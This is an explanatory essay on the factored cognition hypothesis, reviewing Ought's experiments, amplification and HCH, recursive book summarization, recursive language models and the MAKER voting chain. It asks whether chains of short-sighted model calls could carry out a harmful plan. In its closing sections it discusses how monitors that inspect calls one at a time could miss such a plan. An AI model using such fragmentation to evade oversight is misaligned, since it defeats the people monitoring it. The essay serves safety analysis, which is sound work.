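# The factored cognition hypothesis and harmful long-horizon plans

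## What does the factored cognition hypothesis claim, and how could it apply to harmful plans?

Factored cognition means splitting intellectual work among many workers, each of whom does a short piece of thinking and sees only a small part of the whole. The workers can be people or runs of a language model. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that complex cognitive tasks in general can be solved by dividing them, repeatedly if necessary, into self-contained subtasks.

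Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the idea in the late 2010s because it offered a possible way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. But if hard thinking can be divided into smaller tasks, so can the work of developing a long and dangerous plan. A set of model runs might then carry such a plan through even though no single run involves looking ahead or contains the overall plan.

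### What the claim requires

Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, made factored cognition its main project in 2018. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's page introducing the project, uses the term for mechanisms that break learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought also wanted to give these tasks to "individual agents who don't know the big picture", a harder condition that appears in a progress update from July 2018.

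A self-contained subtask is a piece of work that someone can do without knowing the larger task it serves. For example, someone could solve an equation from a physics problem without knowing that it came from physics. Firms and armies have always divided work, but usually among people who know what the larger task is. A junior lawyer who checks one clause of a contract knows that it is a contract and who the client is, and uses that knowledge to fill gaps in the instructions.

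Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* makes three simplifying assumptions: the workers are well-motivated, each has about 15 minutes, and all have the same background knowledge. Because they all know the same things, the group can't gain from giving each part of the work to a specialist, which is how dividing labour usually helps. Anything the group achieves that one member couldn't must therefore come from how somebody arranged the work. Because the scheme assumes good motivation, it doesn't address what the workers want.

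Ought tried two ways of limiting context, the information a worker has to work with. In the experiments described in its end-of-year update (Ought, 2018), participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of a problem. The time pressure seemed to make the problems harder than necessary, and Ought came to favour a limit on text, under which a worker might read and write at most 400 characters. This limit is closer to what the hypothesis is about, because it restricts what passes from one worker to the next without restricting how much each worker can think.

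Language models fit the scheme easily. A call is one run of a model on one prompt, and the model keeps no memory of it unless something writes the result down for the next call. The call's context is whatever the prompt contains. For work that takes more than one call, a developer builds a chain, a set of calls in which the output of some becomes the input of others. The chain runs on a scaffold, which is ordinary software that determines which calls to make, what each prompt contains and what to do with the results. Shared notes are text or files outside the model that carry information from one call to another. The coordinator divides the work and assigns the pieces. It can be a person, a call or an agent (a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, usually with tools, until it finishes a task).

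### Trees and lines

Chains come in two basic shapes, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from March 2018, has a notation that covers both. H is a human worker with 15 minutes, x is the task, and f(x, n) is a procedure that tackles x with at most n calls to H. In a line, each worker receives the problem, the number of calls remaining and the partial answer so far. With three workers:

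f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost of the three workers goes first, with no earlier work to build on, and the outermost finishes the task. The second worker learns about the first one's thinking only from the notes. Ought's Relay experiments worked this way, giving each programmer ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle.

In a tree, a worker asks fresh workers subquestions, and they can ask subquestions of their own. Ought's example is calculating 351 × 5019. The top worker asks one colleague for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, and asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. A third adds those two numbers and one more 5019, and the top worker returns the total, 1,761,669. The colleague who multiplied by 50 never saw the number 351. Only the top worker in a tree receives x and knows what the work is for, whereas everyone in Ought's line receives x.

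Some tasks involve more data than any one worker could read. Ought handles this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unread. With pointers, both shapes can carry out any computation, since each worker could perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

That result supports the hypothesis less than it might seem to, because a worker who performs one step of a machine is following a program that somebody else thought of. Whether workers with little context can also find the program is an open question. Success at carrying out steps already laid down (execution) is weak evidence about the ability to work out what steps to take (planning).

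According to Ought's taxonomy, a wrong answer from a worker in the middle of a chain can also spoil every answer that depends on it, and the chance that some worker fails grows with the number of workers. Repeating a step can correct some of these errors. If a model gets a yes-or-no step right 60% of the time and its tries are independent, the majority verdict of 101 tries is right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict is wrong about 98% of the time. Repetition therefore doesn't help with a hard step, meaning one that the model gets wrong more often than right.

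### Amplification, HCH and the hope behind them

Amplification means making a stronger system by letting a weaker one consult many copies of itself on subtasks. Ought introduces the idea by asking you to think of the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, then to imagine that you could also delegate up to 100 tasks in that time to copies of yourself who reply immediately. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned amplification into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human takes a question, picks a subquestion, gets an answer from the current model, picks another, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. The model then learns to produce that final answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The method only requires that a human with several copies of the model does better than one copy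 alone; a 10% gain from ten copies would be enough. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm divided the problems in the human's place, so the results don't show whether people can divide real problems.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the limit of this process, an idealised tree that Paul Christiano proposed. A human answers a question by consulting copies of the same human, who may consult further copies, with no bound on how many. Nobody could build it, but researchers can use it as a target to compare trained models with. The tree yields an answer only if the people in it pass down smaller questions than they received, since a person who forwards the question unchanged starts an endless regress. Nobody in HCH thinks for long, so it can match a person who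 has thought about something for years only if those years of thought can be divided into short pieces, as the factored cognition hypothesis claims.

Alignment researchers had a practical reason to hope the hypothesis was true. Training a model requires some signal of which outputs are better, and people cannot supply one for work they cannot judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can judge the whole job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways those attacks might interact, and keep splitting until the pieces are small enough to judge, such as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. If all hard work can be split this way, people can oversee very capable systems by judging small pieces. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*,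 contrasts this with systems that developers train only on final results, whose reasoning nobody supervises. Competition was also a worry, because if some hard work cannot be split this way, systems built from small pieces will be weaker than the alternatives, and developers will be tempted to use those instead.

The hypothesis is a claim about what an assembly of small workers can do. The founding texts mostly set aside the separate question of whether the assembly is safe by making assumptions about the workers. Ought assumes they are well-motivated. Christiano and colleagues say their copies have an advantage over human organisations because they have no politics or conflicting preferences, since training prepares each copy only to solve the problem it receives.

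In its taxonomy, Ought raises the worry that every worker may act sensibly on what they see while the overall result still goes wrong, with nobody in a position to notice. It suggests a command that lets a worker inspect the entire tree of questions and answers, but concedes that reasoning about a large tree in small pieces may be as hard as the problems the tree was meant to solve. Ought was thinking of mistakes, but a harmful purpose could escape notice for the same reason.

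### A book that no call has read

A scaffold can summarize a 100,000-word novel without any single call reading more than a twentieth of it. The scaffold splits the novel into 20 parts of 5,000 words and makes 20 calls, each of which summarizes one part in 250 words. A 21st call reads only these summaries, which total 5,000 words, and turns them into a summary of the whole book.

Suppose the novel is a murder mystery. In part 1, a housekeeper complains in half a sentence that the hall clock runs an hour slow. In part 20, the inspector breaks the suspect's alibi "because of the clock". The call on part 1 has to cut 5,000 words to 250, and nothing in those words marks the clock as important, so the summary leaves it out. The summary of part 20 can say that the alibi failed because of a clock, but not why. The 21st call therefore gets the solution without the clue that explains it. Checking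 each of the first 20 summaries against its own part would reveal no error.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with real books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, while their training books averaged over 100,000 words. The model summarised short passages, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one remained. Human judges could rate each summary against the text that went into it without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of data without dividing the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

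On 40 popular books from 2020, a little over 5% of the best model's summaries earned six points out of seven, and over 15% earned five. The model's average score was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the individual subtasks, because errors at each level carry over into the level above. For example, the model mistook a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. It saw only the passage in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, not the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear.

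Wu and colleagues wrote that mystery novels were likely to cause problems. Their method partly addressed this by also giving each call as many earlier summaries as would fit. In the example above, the input for part 20 would then include who the housekeeper is, but not the clock, because the first summary left it out.

A better repair is to pass questions down the tree as well as answers up. When the 21st call finds a clock it cannot explain, it has the scaffold run 20 new calls to search their parts for mentions of clocks. One of them finds the half-sentence, and a final call rewrites the summary. This doubles the number of calls from 21 to 42, and it succeeds because a call detected that something was missing. Wu and colleagues describe a case where that is unlikely, because love or resentment builds up through small details scattered across a book, each too slight to appear in a chapter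 summary. No summary has an obvious gap, so nothing prompts a question unless the coordinator asked about feelings at the start.

### From hard problems to harmful plans

Plans can suffer the same kind of loss when an early step leaves behind something that a much later step needs or has to avoid. People who accept the following inference and people who reject it disagree largely about whether this loss is a minor problem or a fatal one.

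1. Hard cognitive tasks divide into self-contained subtasks. (This is the factored cognition hypothesis.)
2. Making a strategic plan and carrying it out is such a task.
3. Nothing about a harmful aim prevents the division.
4. So a chain of short-sighted calls could carry out a harmful plan, though no call in it looks ahead or knows the plan.

A myopic call chooses its output by how well it does the task in front of it, without weighing later consequences. This is different from having little context. A call that sees a single paragraph might still choose, of two adequate answers, the one that serves some distant end, and a call that sees the entire plan might consider only its own paragraph. The hypothesis concerns what a worker needs to see, so step 4 goes further by assuming that myopic calls can do all the work. Alignment researchers disagree about how much protection myopia would offer.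 The phrase "knows the plan" also needs qualifying, because in Ought's tree the top worker reads the original question, so an aim has to enter somewhere, if only as a line of text in the scaffold.

The evidence for step 1 comes from Ought's experiments with people and from later attempts to divide hard problems among models. Step 2 covers both planning and execution, which the experiments mostly test separately. Tests of how long a sequence a model can complete usually supply the plan at the start, so they test execution. Evidence on whether planning can be divided has to come from systems in which model calls also write the plan. Step 3 depends on traits that harmful plans tend to have and puzzles lack, such as opponents who react and a need for secrecy. The closest to direct evidence for step 4 is the record of incidents in which many AI agents acted together.

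Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume one model with lasting goals, which waits and then acts on them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra described the concern behind these accounts in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. Cotra did not yet know which tests would be convincing evidence that a model is motivated deeply enough not to try to escape human control, and called this, in some sense, the heart of the alignment problem. A safety programme based on these accounts examines a model's motives. If the inference is sound, that examination could find nothing wrong with any call while a dangerous plan went ahead, and anyone hoping to stop the plan would also have to examine the scaffold, the shared notes and the coordinator. If the inference fails at step 1 or step 2, some person or model has to keep a long plan in view, and developers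 know what to watch for. A failure at step 3 alone would be less reassuring, because chains of short-sighted calls could then carry out every other kind of long, difficult project, and safety would depend on whatever feature of harmful projects prevents the calls from completing them.

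## What did Ought and later experimenters find when they divided hard problems?

Experimenters have tested the claim that hard problems divide into self-contained subtasks more directly than any other step of the inference. Ought began by testing it with people, and other groups later tested it with language models.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran Relay, a programming experiment led by Ben Goldhaber. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. In Relay, each player worked for ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, then passed the notes and code to someone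 who had seen none of the earlier work. The handoffs continued until a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours between them and solved four. Only 25 of the puzzles had a chain of more than five people. (The update that Ought published at the end of 2018 has slightly lower counts: 98 people, 281 turns and 47 hours.)

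The relay solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but its 48 hours averaged just 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person working alone might need that long. Even a relay that lost nothing at the handovers would have left some puzzles unfinished.

The longest chain is more informative because it had more time. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code set the first digit of a number wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player stopped. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and other people's code, and ten minutes was not long enough. Having many people look at the code didn't help much, because they were all short of time in the same way, so their errors lacked the independence that majority voting relies on.

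Other chains got stuck on their own notes. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few puzzles, this player spent all ten minutes reading. On another puzzle, some players used their turns to tidy the notes for the next player.

The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. For one puzzle about prime numbers, a predecessor had written that the solution needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle, so it was a fully self-contained subtask. Some chains went well throughout. In one, players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns. In another, players came within 0.00000001 of the correct answer to a different puzzle after 13 turns, which still counted as a failure.

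According to a less favorable second-hand account from another participant, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. If any of the four solutions came about this way, it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

Ought was cautious about these results. Players needed several turns to learn to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next person, rather than get as far as they could themselves. Skill varied so much that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. A small group did most of the work, spread thinly over the 40 puzzles, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Relay also restricted players' time but not their knowledge, since every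 player could read the original puzzle.

### Trees of questions

Mosaic, Ought's web application for tree-shaped experiments, limited what each participant knew by showing them one question at a time. They could answer it or break it into subquestions for others. Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

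A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It added that the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

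Two changes Ought made are relevant to how much a tree needs from its coordinator. Ought had planned to have a person decide who worked on which question next, but the job was harder than expected, so it was given to software. Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition could work. Oracles save time, but a tree with oracles includes people who see more than a small part of the problem.

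In its next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which could be true or false as long as the expert was at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of subclaims and short quotations. A different expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step in the argument passed.

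Ought collected 2,722 judgments. The results below use the settings that accepted the most true claims, among those for which more than 80% of accepted claims were true.

| What the judges read | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A tree with subclaims, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

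The trees did better than guesswork, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and separately for each row. With two other settings, the accuracy of the full trees fell to 59% and 55%. If the hypothesis is right, deeper trees should do better than shallow ones, but the difference between the last two rows is too small to show that. Some judges in the deeper trees also had an advantage, because they could read more text.

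When every step must pass, larger trees reject more true claims. The trees averaged 4.2 steps and accepted 42% of true claims. If steps pass independently, each step of a true claim passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a tree of 20 steps would accept fewer than 2% of true claims. Ought hoped to build trees five levels deep and evaluate claims about whole collections of books, so it would have needed much more reliable judges or a less strict rule.

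The errors are more useful than the totals. At one fairly ordinary setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant immature adults, as anyone who read the whole review could tell from hints such as one character being a college graduate. But the hints were scattered over about 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could be only 200 characters long. Some true claims failed because no short quotation supported them. For example, a paragraph might make it clear that Ebert liked a film even though no single sentence in it praised the film.

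### The argument from ordinary companies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought these disappointments were predictable. Companies have a huge financial incentive to divide thinking work well, yet anyone who has worked in one with more than a dozen employees knows how badly they do it. Wentworth thinks this everyday experience provides far more evidence than any laboratory could collect for the same money. Good intentions do not solve the problem, since most people in a slow bureaucracy are already trying to help. Coordination is scarce, and so are clean ways of passing work between people who know different things.

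Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a deal is for and a lawyer who knows contract law. Together they will usually write a worse contract than a business owner who also knows contract law, because neither can tell which facts the other needs. This problem has persisted for centuries despite strong incentives to fix it.

Wentworth deliberately presented a one-sided case and invited others to correct it. One critic pointed out that start-ups that sell for more than $100 million nearly always have more than 100 employees, and concluded that dividing work must help. Wentworth answered that 100 people have 100 times as many hours as one person, but the hypothesis requires the group to succeed without any member doing a large part of the thinking. Wentworth also accepted that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. In alignment, however, researchers would have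 to divide every problem they met on the way, and the project could fail if they were unable to divide even one.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described design teams of ten people who had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge heavily overlapped. Sometimes the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and the easiest way to solve a problem with a chip was to discover that the customer needed something slightly different. Somebody had to know about both the laser and the algorithm, or both the chip and the customer's needs, to see this. Replacing the ten people with 100 who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

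Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, objected that a tree of copies differs from a company in two ways. Employees have conflicting interests, which economists blame for much of the waste in firms, whereas copies of one person want the same things. Employees are also expensive, whereas a tree can add as many coordinators as it needs. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported this with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other and nobody was cheating, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk because it was hard to know how much a restriction burdened someone else. This lasted until they set a price for each unit of risk and let everyone decide for themselves. Dai accepted that this kind of coordination is laborious,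 but doubted that the effort matters much when labour is free.

Wentworth also described one way a tree of well-meaning copies could go wrong. A copy deep in the tree might answer a question by saying that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it up, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top.

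Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that the comparison with companies missed two further advantages. Everybody in a company has to learn its procedures separately, but a developer who works out a good procedure for one model can use it in every call. Wentworth found this convincing, and said that supporters should put it at the centre of their proposals and test it with people now. Shah also argued that amplification could approximate a group far larger than any human organisation, which could use strategies that a small group cannot. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone could defend almost any idea by supposing that everything changes at an enormous scale.

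Shah was doubtful about small groups before anyone had played the relay, and predicted that a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns. For an easier puzzle, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer alone. He also did not expect a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they had not read, unless they had help such as automation. He thought Ought had picked tasks where success would be strong evidence for the hypothesis but failure would be only weak evidence against it.

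Shah is right that the relay failures are weak evidence about very large trees. But if no affordable experiment with people can count against the hypothesis, none can support it much either. Model calls are cheap and identical, so experiments with them are a better test of what Shah had in mind, although they still use far fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> workers.

### Models given the division

In early tests with models, people chose how to divide the work. EleutherAI, a research collective known for its open language models, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). Examples in the prompt showed how to simplify one part at a time, and the last value the model wrote counted as its answer. On the simplest problems, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time with steps and 15% without. With three levels of nesting, it was right 17% of the time with steps and 1.6% without. By the third level,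 about 80% of the steps contained mistakes.

In that test the model wrote all the steps in one response, so the whole problem was always in its context. EleutherAI also tried splitting the work across separate model calls, using problems about functions defined in terms of other functions. One type of call listed the values to compute first, and another combined them. Splitting the work raised accuracy on the simplest version from 2.8% to 22%, but at the third level accuracy was only 0.9%.

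On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, dividing the problems made almost no difference. GPT-3 scored at most 22.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the data were too messy and that the model had to make large conceptual leaps to get from the words to the right calculation. A person had already found a procedure that always works for the arithmetic, but no single procedure covers the word problems, so somebody still had to plan how to solve them.

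Wu and colleagues' 2021 book summaries also relied on a fixed division, since an ordinary program cut up the text. They rated each summary only against its own input and, in the reinforcement learning stage, made each summarising task a separate episode, so that no reward passed from one task to another. Training therefore did not reward the model for writing a summary of chapter 3 that would raise its score on chapter 20. This is close to a working example of short-sighted calls completing a larger job.

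The training also carried over from small tasks to large ones. Models trained only on the opening part of each book, at most 13 passages and one summary of their summaries, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. But Wu and colleagues found that the whole-book summaries often read like lists of events. They also had another model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. It did better with the collected summaries from one level down than with the single final summary, so the final summary had left out details that readers might ask about.

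Two years later, Anthropic researchers let the model write its own subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares three methods: reasoning aloud in one response, listing and answering subquestions in one response, and answering each subquestion in a separate context that does not include the original question. The researchers tested how faithful the reasoning was, meaning how well the written steps reflect what produces the answer. In one group of tests, they added text to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer. Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning, as one would expect if text cannot influence a response when it is left out of the context.

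The subquestions were generally sensible, but the model sometimes wrote one that nobody could answer without more context. Ought's participants had to learn to avoid the same mistake. It can be hard to notice because the person or model writing the subquestion already has the missing context and may not realise that the reader lacks it.

### Models that choose the division

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave the model much more control. Their scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The first model call, the root, receives only a short description of that text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends pieces to sub-calls and stores the results. A single loop can start thousands of sub-calls, so the root doesn't have to write out each request. At a recursion depth of one,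 sub-calls are ordinary model calls, but at greater depths they can write programs and make sub-calls of their own.

The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the tasks. In one, the system had to answer questions whose answers were spread across several of 1,000 documents. In the other, it had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a list, and even a list of 100 entries has 4,950 pairs.

| Model and task | Model alone | Stored text, no sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
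|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, documents | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they did not fit in its context window. Storing them outside the model and letting it search them raised the score to 88, and dividing the reading among sub-calls added only a few points. An existing coding agent that could open the documents as a file scored 94. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of external storage than for factored cognition.

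The pairs task is better evidence, because GPT-5 failed almost completely on its own even though the list fitted easily into its context. Each extra level of recursion then raised the score, the pattern Ought had looked for in its trees and not found. The test had only 20 questions, though, and the second model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-Coder, did not repeat the pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and that letting sub-calls write code spread those errors further down. On another task, labelling and counting entries, its score fell from 48 at depth one to 26 at depth two.

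*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found similar problems. Deeper recursion led the models to make redundant sub-calls and produce badly formatted output, while running time and cost rose sharply. Shah expected large trees to help and Wentworth expected them to get worse with size, and both outcomes occurred at a depth of two or three. The outcome seems to depend largely on how often individual calls are wrong.

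Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of reasoning problems in which later parts depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them. As a recursive language model it solved 50.6%, and with hints about how to divide the problems it solved 65.6%. Recursion without hints raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93%, but it cut the mathematics score from 26% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11%. With hints, the scores in mathematics and computer science were slightly higher than when the model worked alone. The same model answered the pieces each time, so much of the difference came from how it divided the problem. The system often recovered from a poor first division, but that division still affected the final result.

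*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains a model to divide problems itself. The model can write a question between two special markers, which opens a new context containing only that question. Only the answer returns to the context where the model wrote the question. Ought had to recruit new people, or ask participants to say when they knew too much, to keep each worker's knowledge separate, whereas this model learns to work under that restriction from the start.

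Unlike Ought's experiments, these systems have enough labour to check thousands of pairs, and a model can often find a usable way to divide a problem without help. But the pieces in the successful cases were mostly small, uniform jobs such as labelling an entry, and the mathematics scores show that a capable model may still divide a problem badly when the right division is not obvious.

### What carries over to harmful plans

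None of these experimenters tested a harmful plan, and some of the evidence against the hypothesis matters less for harmful plans than it did for alignment. Wentworth argues that researchers who rely on factored cognition need every problem they meet to be divisible. Someone with a harmful aim needs only one plan that works, and can look for one that divides well. Similarly, a method that takes twelve times as long is a poor basis for a commercial product, because competitors will use something faster, but a person who cares only about the outcome may accept the delay if calls are cheap.

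Other findings suggest that long plans would be harder than the test problems. Relay players could submit a wrong answer to Project Euler and try again, but a real-world plan often has steps that nobody can repeat. A mistake like the one that survived 41 players might show up only when the plan failed. The engineer's story about the laser suggests another difficulty. When something goes wrong during a long project, the best fix may be to change a different part of it, and workers who see only their own part cannot suggest that.

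The experiments also don't show where a plan would come from. In each one, a person supplied the question, and the top worker, the root call or the designer of the scaffold knew it. The recursive language models come closest to a chain that makes its own plan, but the hints made a large difference to their performance. The results therefore give some reason to think that a chain could carry out much of a harmful plan once somebody had divided it well, but much less reason to think that it could manage without a capable coordinator.

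A monitor that tried to catch such a plan by inspecting calls one at a time would be in the position of Ought's judges in the argument experiment, who saw single steps and often failed to notice what was missing. Those judges had help from an expert who had read the whole review and was trying to expose the false claims. A monitor would need similar help from somebody who could see the whole chain.

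## How long a sequence can chained calls carry out when the plan is given?

Even with a good plan, a chain of calls has to carry out every step, and a small error rate per step makes a mistake likely over a long sequence. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its probability of completing s steps without a mistake is p<sup>s</sup>. At 99% per step, this probability is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

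### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how long a task can be before a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. If the model gets each step right with probability p, that length is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model carry out a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

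The calculation assumes that p stays the same from the first step to the last. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that involves no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan.

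Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best one, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they became less accurate as the conversation went on.

The growing length of the conversation was part of the cause. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but errors in the record still made them worse. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

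Two changes counteracted this effect. Models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting the earlier turns helped. A chain leaves those turns out if each call receives only the current state of the work. The next call would still receive any error in the running total, but it would not see the record of past errors.

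Reasoning also increased how much a single call could do. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, addition is a forgiving test because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, while many plans have steps that need the result of the step before.

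### One call per move

Two months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how far a chain can get if it corrects errors at every step, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, played the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves.

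In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one response usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no errors. For each move, its scaffold did the following:

1. It wrote a prompt containing the rules of the puzzle, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
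2. It sent the prompt to several separate calls, each of which returned one move and the resulting position.
3. It discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format.
4. It counted identical answers as votes, and made more calls until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.
5. It put the winning move and position into the next prompt and dropped everything else.

Under the strategy, each call moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a larger disk. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the call makes the only legal move that leaves that disk where it is. Neither case requires planning beyond the current move.

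To see why the voting works so well, suppose that a step has one right answer, with probability p, and one wrong answer. Each new vote moves the lead by one in either direction. The right answer is first to get k votes ahead with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

In other words, voting raises the odds of a correct answer to the power k. A model that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. With a lead of three votes, the odds become 19<sup>3</sup>, or 6,859 to 1. The chance of getting all s steps right is then

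(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

The lead in votes needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. For a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, a 95% chance of completing the whole task requires a lead of three votes for 200 steps, six for a million and nine for a billion. The total number of model calls therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. The votes on a single step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows in proportion to s.

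This calculation depends on voting after every step. If each call performs m steps and the votes are on the whole batch, the cost grows exponentially with m, because a long answer is unlikely to be right from start to finish. At 95% accuracy per step, completing a million-step task with calls that each perform 100 steps would cost over 100 times as much in total as using calls that each perform one. This comparison slightly favours single-step calls because it leaves out the cost of rereading the rules and strategy in every call.

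Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. On single moves, small models of this kind made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models and cost much less. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were close to independent. From these trials, Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough.

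Without voting, a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has about a 1 in 10<sup>456</sup> chance of finishing a sequence of over a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%.

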